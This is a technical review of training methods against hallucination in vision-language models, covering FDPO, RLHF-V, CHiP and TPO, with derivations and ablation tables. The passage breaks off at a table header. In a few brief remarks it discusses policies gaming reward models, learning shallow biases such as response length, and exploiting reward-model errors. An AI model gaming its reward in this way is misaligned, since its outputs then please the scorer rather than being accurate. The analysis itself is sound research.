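InstructBLIP consists of an image encoder, a QFormer that extracts the image features relevant to the instruction, and the language model Vicuna, which writes the text. To make a reward model, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the last layer, which gives probabilities for the next token, with a classification head that gives probabilities for the labels. They trained Vicuna and the head and left the rest of the network unchanged.

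The reward model reads the image, the instruction and the complete description in a single forward pass. The head produces label probabilities at every token, but only those at the last token of each segment count. By then the network has read the whole segment and everything before it. If the segments end at tokens $T_1, \dots, T_m$ and have labels $c_1, \dots, c_m$, the training loss for one description is

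$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{head}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(c_j \mid x, y_{\le T_j})$$

where $x$ stands for the image and the instruction. One pass is enough for any number of segments. Vicuna reads from left to right, so the score of a segment depends on earlier text but never on later text.

The researchers built one reward model that scored sentences and one that scored segments. For the sentence model, a program split each description into sentences, and a sentence counted as inaccurate if any part of it was inaccurate or unsure. The segment model used the annotators' own segments. Each model had a binary version, which merged analysis with accurate text, and a ternary version, which kept analysis as a separate class. The table shows how often each version predicted the right label on the test descriptions.

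| Unit | Binary | Ternary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 79.2% | 71.4% |
| Segment | 83.9% | 77.2% |

Training only the new head, with all of InstructBLIP fixed, lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Training the head and Vicuna's last layer brought the binary models within one point of the figures in the table. In a separate test, adding the second half of the training data barely improved the reward model. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 71.4% with a quarter of the data, 73.9% with half and 74.1% with all of it.

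### Sentences, segments and given boundaries

The segment model and the sentence model classify different things, so the segment model's higher accuracy does not show that finer scoring is more reliable. Suppose a description says "A man in a red coat sits on a bench" and the coat is blue. If the annotator marks only "red" as inaccurate, the sentence contains three segments, two of them accurate. A model that labels everything accurate gets two of the three segments right but gets the sentence wrong. The two tests also have different mixes of labels, and always guessing the most common label gives a different accuracy on each.

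The segment model's evaluation also relied on information that would be unavailable in use, namely where the annotators' segments end. The model does not receive these boundaries as input, but training and testing take its output only at the tokens where an annotated segment ends. A boundary in the middle of a sentence usually marks a change of label, so its position gives some information about the labels. Gunjal and colleagues describe the resulting accuracy as an upper bound.

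Best-of-n sampling requires scores for new descriptions, which have no annotated segments. The researchers had not trained a model to find segment boundaries, so they could not use the segment model. The sentence model is less accurate, but it can score new descriptions because a program can split any text into sentences.

Whitehead and colleagues later measured how hard it is to find the segments. They trained versions of LLaVA, another vision-language model, to label every token in M-HalDetect as hallucinated or not. A predicted span counted as correct if it had the right label and its overlap with an annotated span was at least half of the text the two covered together. The best model trained only on the human labels reached an F1 score of 31.5%. When the researchers gave it the annotated spans and took a majority vote of its token labels within each one, it reached 81.6%, close to the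 original segment model's 83.2%. The 31.5% and 81.6% scores average over the classes differently, so the 50-point gap is only a rough measure, but finding the spans is clearly much harder than classifying them.

Some of that difficulty arises because annotators label span boundaries inconsistently. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, notes that such variation can change span-level results substantially, and that scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. *HalluScope* (2026) nevertheless trains models to find hallucinated spans, using GRPO with a reward for both finding all the errors and marking them precisely.

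A specialised model soon lost its advantage in judging whole sentences. Whitehead and colleagues prompted GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024, to judge the test sentences, and it achieved an F1 score of 79.6%, against 78.4% for the binary sentence model. M-HalDetect remained useful as a test set, for example for the reward model in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026).

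### Choosing among sampled descriptions

For best-of-n, Gunjal and colleagues combined the sentence scores into one number. If $p_j$ is the probability that sentence $j$ is inaccurate, a description with $m$ sentences scores

$$S(y) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log(1-p_j)$$

A lower score is better, and 0 means that the reward model assigns every sentence a zero probability of containing a hallucination. If it assigns probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 to the sentences about the man, the invented dog and the tree, the description scores 0.80. A version that replaces the dog sentence with another sentence rated 0.05 would score 0.05, so best-of-n would choose that version.

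Because the score is an average, an error counts for less in a longer description. Adding three safe sentences to the first description would improve its score from 0.80 to 0.43, even though it would still mention the dog. The formula also doesn't reward coverage, so a single safe sentence scores as well as a detailed description that is equally safe.

The binary reward model worked poorly for this purpose because it penalised hallucinations, as intended, but scored subjective analysis very favourably. The researchers suspect that harmless analysis is easier to recognise than a correct factual statement. For example, a remark about a peaceful mood might get a $p_j$ of 0.01, while a true sentence about a small object in the background might get 0.15 because the model has less confidence in it. When averaged over a description, such differences favour general remarks over facts, even if the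 model labels every sentence correctly.

They therefore used the ternary model, which distinguishes analysis from accurate description, and reported that the problem was smaller. The extra class may not remove the problem entirely, because a sentence that the model confidently classifies as analysis still scores well if the score depends only on the probability of the inaccurate class, as in the formula above.

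### Deriving FDPO from DPO

The direct method, fine-grained direct preference optimisation (FDPO), trains InstructBLIP on the annotated segments. It needs segment boundaries only during training, when the annotators have already supplied them, so it avoids the problem that ruled out the segment reward model.

DPO requires preferences between pairs of responses, which M-HalDetect does not contain, so FDPO treats each segment as a separate example. Here $x$ is everything before the segment, including the image, the instruction and the earlier text, and $y$ is the segment itself. Gunjal and colleagues present the loss as an adaptation of DPO without deriving it, but a short derivation shows that it relies on an unstated assumption.

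Suppose each segment has a reward $r(x,y)$, and an annotator marks it as accurate with probability $\sigma(r(x,y))$. This takes the place of the Bradley-Terry model and compares one reward with zero instead of with another reward. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a reward equals $\beta\rho(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$ under its best policy, where $\rho(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Substituting this gives

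$$P(\text{accurate} \mid x, y) = \sigma\big(\beta\rho(y) + \beta \log Z(x)\big)$$

In DPO, the term with $Z(x)$ cancels because the two responses have the same prompt. A single segment has no counterpart to cancel it. FDPO simply drops the term, which leaves

$$\ell_{\text{FDPO}} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(\beta\rho(y)) & \text{if the segment is accurate} \\ -\log \sigma(-\beta\rho(y)) & \text{if the segment is inaccurate} \end{cases}$$

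Training makes accurate segments more likely than they were under the reference model and inaccurate ones less likely. It skips neutral segments. (The published formula assigns these a value of $-\infty$, which would make the loss infinite if a programmer implemented it literally.)

All tokens in a segment receive the same weight: $\beta\sigma(-\beta\rho)$ upwards in an accurate segment and $\beta\sigma(\beta\rho)$ downwards in an inaccurate one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the paper's setting, both weights start at 0.25 and shrink as the segment's probability moves in the right direction. Credit has the same granularity as the labels, and no segment gets credit or blame for the text that follows it. An "inaccurate" label also gives the policy no correct text to learn from, a gap that RLHF-V later addressed with human corrections.

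### What dropping the normalising term assumes

Leaving out $\beta \log Z(x)$ amounts to assuming that $Z(x) = 1$ at every point in every description. This can't be right in general. Suppose an accurate segment has a reward of +1 and an inaccurate one −1, and at some point in a description the reference model writes an accurate segment 90% of the time. Then

$$Z(x) = 0.9\,e^{1/0.5} + 0.1\,e^{-1/0.5} \approx 6.66$$

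The best policy multiplies the probability of each accurate segment by $e^2/6.66 \approx 1.11$, which raises their total probability from 90% to 99.8%. Without $Z(x)$, the factor would be $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and the total would exceed 600%, which is impossible. With these rewards, $Z(x)$ equals 1 only when about 12% of the reference model's segments are accurate.

FDPO can still be useful, since it moves the probability of individual segments in the right direction even if its targets are inconsistent. But it can make one accurate segment much more likely by taking probability from other equally accurate wordings. This may encourage the policy to learn the particular phrases in the training data. Gunjal and colleagues did see severe overfitting and unstable training when they used FDPO to train all of Vicuna. They settled on training the QFormer and the output layer, with a low learning rate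 and at most five passes over the data.

Later methods for single responses with good or bad labels handle the missing term more carefully, although they apply to whole responses. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares the change in a response's probability with a reference point that reflects how far the policy has drifted overall, instead of with zero. In *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) train a second network to estimate $\beta \log Z(x)$ for each prompt. They show that leaving this term out would bias their method's training when the responses come from a fixed dataset rather than the current policy.

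There is also an argument in favour of the simpler loss. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, show that it limits how large the DPO loss can be. Let $a = \beta\rho(y_w)$ and $b = \beta\rho(y_l)$ for a good and a bad response to the same prompt. Then

$$-\log\sigma(a-b) \;<\; -\log\sigma(a) - \log\sigma(-b)$$

The left side is the DPO loss, and the right side is the sum of two separate FDPO-style losses. The inequality holds because the right side equals $\log(1 + e^{b-a} + e^{-a} + e^{b})$, and the left side is the same expression without the positive terms $e^{-a}$ and $e^{b}$. Making the separate losses small therefore makes the DPO loss small. In experiments, the plain version did worse than DPO, but subtracting a running average from the rewards made it perform about as well.

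This guarantee holds only if the good and bad examples have the same prompts. In FDPO, the prompt includes all the earlier text of the description, so accurate and inaccurate segments rarely have the same prompt.

### Human evaluation on 50 images

To compare the methods, Gunjal and colleagues generated descriptions of 50 further COCO images and had them labelled by hand under the M-HalDetect instructions. The truthful share in the table is the fraction of words not labelled inaccurate, excluding words labelled as analysis. The last column gives the average score $S(y)$ from the reward model. At temperature 0, a model always writes its most probable next token, while at temperature 1 it samples tokens according to their probabilities.

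| Method | Truthful share | Reward model score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original InstructBLIP, temperature 0 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| FDPO, analysis ignored, temperature 0 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| FDPO, analysis ignored, temperature 1 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| FDPO, analysis penalised, temperature 0 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| FDPO, analysis penalised, temperature 1 | 0.58 | 1.03 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Best-of-64 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
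| Worst-of-64 | 0.53 | 1.76 |

FDPO cut the hallucinated share from 29% to 17%, a reduction of 41%. Best-of-16 reduced it by 38% and best-of-64 by 55%. With only 50 images, the difference of one percentage point in hallucinated share between FDPO and best-of-16 is little evidence that either is better. If the truthful share has a standard deviation of 20 points across images, the average over 50 images has a standard error of almost three points. Best-of-64 may well be better than FDPO, but the evidence is also weak.

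At temperature 1, FDPO's truthful share falls to 0.75, still above the original model's 0.71 at temperature 0, where one would expect the original to hallucinate least. There is no figure for the original at temperature 1, so FDPO's effect on sampled text is unknown.

The reward model scored best-of-16 well ahead of FDPO, at 0.36 against 0.48 (lower is better), although people found the two equally truthful. Choosing the best-scoring of 16 descriptions favours those that the reward model overrates. FDPO never used the reward model, so its score doesn't have this bias. The reward model does detect real errors, because when worst-of-64 used it to pick the lowest-rated descriptions, almost half of their descriptive content was false.

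Best-of-64 takes a lot of computation because InstructBLIP has to generate 64 descriptions for every one that the user receives, and the reward model has to score them all. Going from 16 to 64 samples quadruples this work and raises the truthful share by five points. Gunjal and colleagues call the method prohibitively slow for real applications. FDPO needs a training run, but afterwards each description takes the same computation as before. On these numbers, FDPO is the more practical choice for a model that will describe many images.

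The comparison is weaker evidence on whether a separate reward model is worthwhile during training. The researchers used best-of-n as a stand-in for reinforcement learning, which they left for future work. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy, and it averages the sentence scores into one number, so it doesn't assign credit to individual sentences. PPO with the same reward model could learn to write better descriptions than any of 64 samples from the original InstructBLIP. It could also exploit the reward model's mistakes far more thoroughly than choosing among 64 samples can. Later work on subsentence rewards did train vision-language models on-policy in this way.

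The two methods also use the labels in slightly different forms. FDPO learns from the annotated segments, while the reward model for best-of-n learns from whole sentences, which are labelled inaccurate if any part is wrong. An advantage for either method could come from this difference.

The truthful share also does not measure coverage, so a description that mentions only the man and the bench can score a perfect 1. Gunjal and colleagues noticed that some descriptions had become slightly more generic and perhaps less precise, and suggested additional reward models for detail and informativeness. Without a measure of coverage, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from leaving things out.

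### Penalising analysis

FDPO worked when it ignored analysis segments, but treating them as inaccurate removed the whole benefit. The truthful share was then 0.70 at temperature 0, about the same as without any training, and 0.58 at temperature 1, compared with 0.75 when FDPO ignored analysis. These figures exclude analysis words, so the fall reflects more errors in the factual content.

Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the cause is how InstructBLIP ends its descriptions. The last sentence is often a general remark about the scene, followed by the token that ends the response. Making that remark less likely also means the policy reaches its usual stopping point less often. It may instead keep describing after it has covered everything it can recognise, and begin to invent details. They did not report the lengths of the descriptions, which would have been a simple check.

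Experiments on other models support this explanation. In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) studied what makes vision-language models end a description. Ordinary training on long, detailed captions lowers the probability of the end token at every position where the caption continues, even if the model has already described everything it can recognise in the image. They removed this effect but still trained the model to stop where the captions stop. After this training on one dataset, LLaVA-1.5's descriptions shrank from about 101 to 76 words on average, and the share that mentioned an absent object fell from 50% to 37%. The descriptions still mentioned 74% of the objects in the images, down from 77%, so most of the lost text had evidently added little correct information.

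FDPO cannot detect such a side effect during training because its examples are descriptions from the original InstructBLIP, most of which stop soon after the closing remark. If the policy starts to write something else at that point, the new text has no labels and the loss does not include it. An on-policy method would sample these longer descriptions and, with an accurate reward model, penalise the errors in them.

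The penalty is also questionable because the researchers explicitly asked for the mood or atmosphere of the image in several M-HalDetect prompts. A policy that avoids all analysis would fail to follow these prompts.

### Descriptions by other models

The reward model was trained only on InstructBLIP's descriptions, so it might have failed on text with different kinds of errors. Gunjal and colleagues tested this by using it for best-of-16 selection with two other vision-language models. The truthful share rose from 0.805 to 0.834 for LLaVA and from 0.476 to 0.707 for mPLUG-Owl.

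Hallucination falls by 15% for LLaVA. For mPLUG-Owl, the hallucinated share falls from 0.524 to 0.293, a reduction of about 44%. The paper's abstract gives 57%, which doesn't match these results. About 56% of the original hallucination remained, so the abstract may have mistakenly reported the remaining share as the reduction.

Selection improved mPLUG-Owl by a large margin, but the model had been wrong more than half the time, so it had a lot of room to improve. LLaVA started higher, possibly because its training had included many detailed descriptions, and gained only three points. With 50 images, that gain could be due to chance.

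The reward model also appears to score LLaVA's descriptions too favourably. It gave the selected LLaVA descriptions an average score of 0.159, better than the 0.26 for InstructBLIP's best-of-64, yet people found them less truthful (0.834 against 0.87). Its scores can therefore help to choose between descriptions by the same model, but are less reliable for judging which of two models hallucinates more.

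## RLHF-V: learning from human corrections without a reward model

FDPO makes a false segment less likely, but its labels contain no correct text to replace it. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had annotators write that text. They trained a vision-language model on pairs of original and corrected responses, using a variant of DPO that gives more weight to the corrected words. Hallucination fell, but ordinary DPO on the same pairs reduced it almost as much, so most of the benefit probably came from the corrections themselves.

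### Rewriting the false segments

Yu and colleagues started from Muffin, a vision-language model built on a 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna. Muffin answered 1,400 prompts from an existing instruction dataset and a set of image-description requests written by GPT-4. Annotators replaced the hallucinated segments of each response and left the rest unchanged. The corrected responses average 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the corrections concern objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

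Suppose the man on the bench has a bag at his feet, and Muffin writes "A dog lies at his feet." The annotator changes "dog" to "bag". The original sentence becomes the rejected response and the corrected one the preferred response. Training only on the label "inaccurate" would make "dog" less likely, but other words would gain the probability it loses, and "cat" may gain more than "bag". Yu and colleagues raise this objection to Gunjal and colleagues' work.

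Rankings have a similar gap. If two responses both misread a clock, an annotator can still pick the better one, but the correct time appears nowhere in the data.

### Preference, bias and noise

Yu and colleagues describe the difference between a preferred and a rejected response as a sum of three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is what the annotator cared about, such as the response not mentioning a dog that isn't in the image. $Y_s$ is a shallow bias, a feature that correlates with preferred responses but played no part in the judgement, such as more frequent use of certain words. $Y_n$ is random variation in how the same content is worded.

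Two independently written descriptions differ in all these respects, and ranking them does not identify which differences determined the preference. Noise averages out with more data, but bias toward superficial features does not. Learning that bias is a form of reward hacking.

The equation sorts the differences into kinds to explain what a correction removes, and nobody estimates its terms. Because the annotator keeps the original wording, $Y_n$ almost disappears. Yu and colleagues argue that $Y_s$ disappears too, but this is less certain. If annotators often delete doubtful details, corrected responses will be slightly vaguer than the originals, and the policy can learn to say less.

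### The dense DPO score

Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens in a response. Dense DPO replaces this sum with a weighted average. If $U$ is the set of unchanged tokens and $C$ the set of tokens in corrected segments, the score is

$$s_\pi(y) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i \in U} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{i \in C} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big], \qquad N = |U| + \gamma |C|$$

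Yu and colleagues set $\gamma = 5$. The divisor $N$ prevents the length of a response from affecting its score. The rest of the DPO loss stays the same, with $\beta = 0.5$.

In "A bag lies at his feet", counting each word as one token, five words are unchanged and one is corrected, so $N = 5 + 5 = 10$. "Bag" has a weight of 5/10 and every other word 1/10. In a plain average, each word would have a weight of 1/6. The rejected sentence has the same weights, with "dog" in place of "bag".

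Suppose the reference model gives "dog" a probability of 30% and "bag" 10%, and training changes these to 15% and 20%. Each change is a factor of two, or 0.69 on the logarithmic scale. If no other word's probability changes, the improvement is 1.39 under ordinary DPO and half that, 0.69, under dense DPO.

So the factor of 5 raises the weight of "bag" only relative to its neighbours. Its absolute weight falls from 1 in ordinary DPO to 0.5 in dense DPO. In a 64-word response with eight corrected words, $N$ is 96 and each corrected word has a weight of about 0.05. The loss therefore flattens much later than in ordinary DPO, as if $\beta$ were smaller, and the policy can move further from the reference model before the updates become small.

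The arithmetic also explains why ordinary DPO might do well on corrected pairs. The first word, "A", follows the same text in both versions, so it has the same probability in both and its contributions to the loss cancel exactly. The words "lies at his feet" follow "bag" in one version and "dog" in the other, so their contributions are probably similar but don't cancel completely. This leaves most of the training signal on "dog" and "bag", even though the algorithm isn't given a label marking the wrong word. Two independently written descriptions share almost no text, so their contributions don't cancel in this way.

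The divisor can disturb this cancellation. If the annotator writes "brown leather bag", the corrected sentence has three words with a weight of 5, and $N$ rises to 20. "A" then has a weight of 1/20 in the preferred sentence and 1/10 in the rejected one, so training makes this harmless shared word slightly less likely.

### Corrections against weighting

The main evaluation is MHumanEval, in which people marked the hallucinations in responses to 146 prompts. It combines 50 image descriptions from Object HalBench, a test for invented objects, with the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench. RLHF-V reduced the share of responses with a hallucinated object from 33.6% to 21.9%, which is the 34.8% reduction reported in the abstract. The share with any type of hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a reduction of 26%.

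Besides using dense DPO, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a large collection of short questions about images with human answers, before training it on the corrections. They also stopped cropping training images at random, because a crop can remove an object that the accompanying text mentions. The table gives the percentage of responses with each type of hallucination as the researchers added or removed these components. The last column covers only MMHal-Bench.

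| Training | Objects | Positions | Numbers | All types | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin, before training | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 | 68.8 |
| VQAv2 only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 | 58.3 |
| VQAv2, then ordinary DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 | 54.2 |
| VQAv2, then dense DPO (RLHF-V) | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 | 52.1 |
| RLHF-V with random cropping | 18.5 | 13.7 | 14.4 | 59.6 | 54.2 |

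The VQAv2 stage accounts for half of the overall reduction, 9.6 of 19.2 percentage points. It mainly reduced errors about numbers and did not reduce errors about objects. The corrections then lowered the rate by another 9.6 points with dense DPO or 7.6 with ordinary DPO.

The difference between the two kinds of DPO is two points, or three responses out of 146. Dense DPO made fewer errors about positions (11 responses against 17), ordinary DPO made fewer about numbers (17 against 21), and they tied on objects. Differences of this size can easily arise by chance. Even cropping, which should do harm, lowered object errors by five responses. The experiment is too small to support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that dense DPO has an advantage. It also changes two things at once, since the dense score has both the heavier weights and the divisor $N$.

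The corrections look more valuable than the weighting, though the table does not compare them with other data. To make that comparison, Yu and colleagues replaced them with 2,200 whole-response preferences about hallucination from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. Training on 200 corrections gave about the same hallucination rate as training on roughly ten times as many preferences. Granularity may not be the only reason for the gap, because the two datasets also use different prompts, and the corrections address Muffin's own mistakes while the preferences compare responses from a version of LLaVA.

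On Object HalBench, which compares the objects in a description with the labels of a COCO image, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. Later measurements suggest that much of this fall came before the training on corrections. In *CHiP*, Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025) measured 21.5% for the Muffin model with only the VQAv2 training. This is hard to reconcile with MHumanEval, where VQAv2 did not reduce object errors. Part of the explanation could be that training on short answers made the descriptions shorter, so they named fewer objects and had fewer chances to be wrong.

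Yu and colleagues also tested whether the model still invents objects that usually appear in a scene, such as people in a street. For ten common objects in each of four kinds of scene, they compared the hallucination rate within the scene with the rate over all images. Averaged over the four scenes, the rate rose from 3.9% over all images to 5.6% within the scene for RLHF-V, and from 21.8% to 31.0% for LLaVA-1.5. They interpret RLHF-V's smaller rise, 1.7 points against 9.2, as resistance to over-generalisation. But RLHF-V hallucinates these objects much less over all images too, and the proportional increase is about 43% for both models.

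### Comparison with LLaVA-RLHF

The clearest alternative at the time was a holistic reward model, which Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built for LLaVA-RLHF in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. They collected 10,000 comparisons for $3,000, with annotators choosing the response with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if they saw no difference. They then trained the policy with PPO. LLaVA-RLHF hallucinated more than RLHF-V on MHumanEval, but the two systems differ in many ways.

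| | LLaVA-RLHF | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 10,000 choices between whole responses | 1,400 corrected responses |
| Training on the feedback | holistic reward model and PPO | dense DPO |
| Language model (13B) | Vicuna 1.5 | Vicuna 1.0 |
| Image encoder and resolution | CLIP, 336 pixels | BEiT-3, 448 pixels |
| Extra supervised data | 122,000 examples from three datasets, including VQAv2 | VQAv2 |
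| Additional reward information | image captions, known answers, length penalty | none |
| Responses with any hallucination | 72.6% | 55.5% |
| Responses with a hallucinated object | 37.7% | 21.9% |

The number of labels is also a poor measure of annotation effort, because rewriting several segments presumably takes longer than choosing between two responses. RLHF-V does save computation. Its DPO training took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs and needed only the policy and a frozen copy, while PPO also needs a reward model and a value model. LLaVA-RLHF did better on the complex reasoning questions in LLaVA-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, where GPT-4 rated its answers at 111.4, against 91.6 for RLHF-V.

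An experiment in LLaVA-RLHF further illustrates the weakness of its holistic reward. On MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 scores responses from 0 to 6, a supervised 7B model scored 1.8. PPO with a 13B reward model left that score unchanged but raised the LLaVA-Bench score from 86.3 to 93.4. Sun and colleagues attribute this to longer responses, which the reward model favoured even though they were no more accurate. This is an example of the shallow bias that Yu and colleagues warn about.

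Sun and colleagues responded by giving the reward model more information, either five human captions of a COCO image or a written explanation of the right answer, during both training and use. The algorithm also subtracted reward for longer responses and for wrong answers to questions with a known answer. With these changes, the MMHal-Bench score rose to 2.1. The policy still received a single reward for each response, so better information can help even without separate rewards for parts of a response.

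### Corrections the policy would not have written

Unlike a sampled response, a corrected response might be one the policy would never have written. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that DPO can barely learn such off-policy text. The DPO loss depends on how far a word's probability has moved from the reference model's, not on whether the word has become likely.

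Suppose the reference model gives "bag" a probability of only 0.01%. If training raises this to 1%, its log-probability rises by 4.6. With $\beta = 0.5$, that alone shrinks ordinary DPO's update to less than a fifth of its initial size, before counting any change in "dog", even though the policy still rarely writes "bag". This should be less of a problem for dense DPO, because dividing by $N$ keeps the updates large for longer.

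Yang and colleagues state the problem in terms of responses with near-zero probability. That is too broad, because almost any particular long response has a tiny probability, even one the policy has just sampled. The relevant probability for a correction is that of the new words at the point where they appear.

They addressed this by first training the policy to imitate the corrections. GPT-4V corrected 4,800 responses from LLaVA-1.5 with minimal changes. They fine-tuned the policy on these corrected responses and a second set of good answers, then used the fine-tuned model as both the starting point and the reference model for DPO. The table shows the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object on AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images.

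| Training | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| Imitation only | 23.2% | 21.4% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 27.5% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 11.6% | 12.8% |
| The same, without weights for errors | 12.6% | 14.6% |

This method gives more weight to sentences in which GPT-4V found serious hallucinations or misreadings of the image. Removing the weights worsens results by one or two points, compared with 11 to 15 for removing the imitation step. As in RLHF-V's own ablation, the weighting has a small effect compared with changing the data or how the policy is first trained on it. The descriptions also became less complete, with coverage falling from 51.6% to 47.9% for the smaller model.

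Two smaller results from RLHF-V are consistent with the importance of familiar text. When Yu and colleagues applied their method to LLaVA using corrections of Muffin's responses, the hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms. When they fine-tuned RLHF-V on 1,200 detailed descriptions by GPT-4V, it mentioned about 1.8 times as many objects, but the share of responses with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. GPT-4V describes details that the smaller model can't reliably detect, so training the smaller model to imitate it encourages guessing. A minimal correction changes a response's claims without training the model to add detail throughout.

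### CHiP: three levels of text and a damaged image

CHiP, by Fu and colleagues, applies DPO at several levels at once and uses a later version of the RLHF-V data with about 5,000 pairs. People wrote the corrections, but a program finds the changed segments by comparing the responses in each pair, so nobody has to mark them.

The training loss has four terms. The response term is ordinary DPO. The segment term gives extra weight to the changed segments, much as dense DPO does. The token term compares the policy's full set of next-token probabilities with the reference model's at every position, and adds up the differences for the preferred and the rejected response, but it doesn't identify which tokens are false. The image term keeps the preferred response fixed and trains the policy to assign it a higher probability with the original image than with a noisy copy.

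The following results are for LLaVA-1.6 with 7 billion parameters. Both columns give the percentage of responses with a hallucination.

| Terms in the loss | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Response (ordinary DPO) | 11.0 | 43.8 |
| Response, segment, token | 9.2 | 42.4 |
| Response, image | 9.8 | 41.7 |
| Response, image, token | 8.6 | 40.6 |
| Response, image, segment | 6.1 | 40.8 |
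| All four | 4.9 | 39.6 |

Without the image term, the two finer text terms together improve the Object HalBench rate by less than two points, or about five descriptions out of 300. With the image term, adding the segment term alone lowers the rate from 9.8% to 6.1%. This is better evidence for segment weighting than RLHF-V's ablation, although the difference is still only about eleven descriptions.

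However, it doesn't isolate the effect of granularity. The segment term is a second DPO loss on the same pairs, and for LLaVA-1.6 it has three times the weight of the first. Adding it therefore makes the training on text much stronger and also shifts that training towards the changed segments. A comparison with a second copy of the ordinary loss, at the same weight, would have separated these effects.

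Models trained with CHiP also describe less of the image. On AMBER, ordinary DPO left LLaVA-1.6's coverage at 61.0%, while CHiP lowered it to 57.8%. The share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 38.9% to 24.5%. That change is much larger than the loss of coverage, but some of it may come from omitting objects. For Muffin, coverage fell from 48.3% to 46.9% with ordinary DPO and 45.3% with CHiP. These drops in coverage fit the suspicion that corrected pairs carry a bias towards saying less.

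### TPO: rewarding dependence on the image

Token preference optimisation (TPO) obtains a score for each token from the policy itself. In *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) run the policy on the original image and on a noisy copy. For each token $i$ they take the difference $s_i$ between its raw scores in the two runs, before the network converts these scores into probabilities. A large $s_i$ means that the token depends heavily on the image. They turn it into a reward between 0.5 and 1.5:

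$$c_i = \begin{cases} 0.5 + \sigma(s_i) & \text{in the preferred response} \\ 1.5 - \sigma(s_i) & \text{in the rejected response} \end{cases}$$

If noise lowers the raw score of "bag" by 3, "bag" gets a reward of 1.45 in the preferred response. A word such as "at" gets a neutral reward of 1 if the noise doesn't change its score.

TPO multiplies each token's probability by its reward. Inside the logarithm, this multiplication becomes an addition, so each token contributes

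$$\log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})} + \log \frac{c_i^{\pi}}{c_i^{\text{ref}}}$$

to the DPO loss. The first part is ordinary DPO, with the same weight on every token. The second part begins at zero, because the policy and the reference model start out identical. Training then raises it in preferred responses and lowers it in rejected ones. Since $c_i$ falls as $s_i$ grows in a rejected response, both changes make the tokens depend more on the image. Unlike dense DPO, TPO doesn't give important words more of the ordinary update. It adds a second objective for each token.

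Gu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on about 5,000 RLHF-V pairs without using the marked segments. They also ran ordinary DPO and their own reproduction of RLHF-V. The table gives the results for the 7B model. The AMBER results are for yes/no questions.

| Method | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | AMBER F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 61.5% | 74.3 |
| RLHF-V | 60.4% | 78.5 |
| Ordinary DPO | 58.3% | 82.1 |
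| TPO, rejected responses only | 53.1% | 84.8 |
| TPO, preferred responses only | 56.3% | 84.5 |
| TPO | 51.0% | 85.0 |
| TPO with reversed rewards | 64.6% | 80.7 |

RLHF-V's weighting again shows no clear advantage over ordinary DPO. It does worse on both of these tests but better on HallusionBench, a set of questions about misleading images, where it gets 48.3% correct and DPO gets 43.8%. The two runs used different learning rates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weighting.

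TPO did better than ordinary DPO, and reversing the rewards removed the benefit, so the dependence on the image evidently matters. It is less clear whether that dependence has to be rewarded token by token. Before training, the average $s_i$ in LLaVA's responses was 1.48 for nouns and adjectives and 0.83 for other words. After training, the averages were 5.67 and 4.59. Words of every kind became much more sensitive to the image, including those that describe little of it. mDPO, an earlier method that compares images at the level of the whole response, had a hallucination rate of 54.0% on MMHal-Bench, or about three more responses out of 96 than TPO, although it used different training data.

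TPO needs less human work than RLHF-V only if the preference pairs already exist. RLHF-V's corrected pairs differ mainly where the errors were, and ordinary DPO can use that information without marked segments. Another approach guides DPO with token rewards from a separate model.

### Whole-response pairs from the policy itself

If unfamiliar text is a serious obstacle, pairs that the policy writes itself could be more useful than human corrections, even with no information about where the errors are. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IRIS* with LLaVA-1.5 7B. They first trained the model to imitate 5,700 answers from the RLHF-V data. The model then wrote five responses to each prompt, and the researchers selected the best and worst using a score based on the model's own probabilities. The score is higher for responses that training has made more likely, but is reduced if this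 increase is larger without the image than with it. The researchers then trained the model on the selected pairs with DPO and repeated the procedure with the updated model.

They ran the same two rounds with the human-corrected pairs for comparison. The table gives the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object.

| Training | AMBER | Object HalBench |
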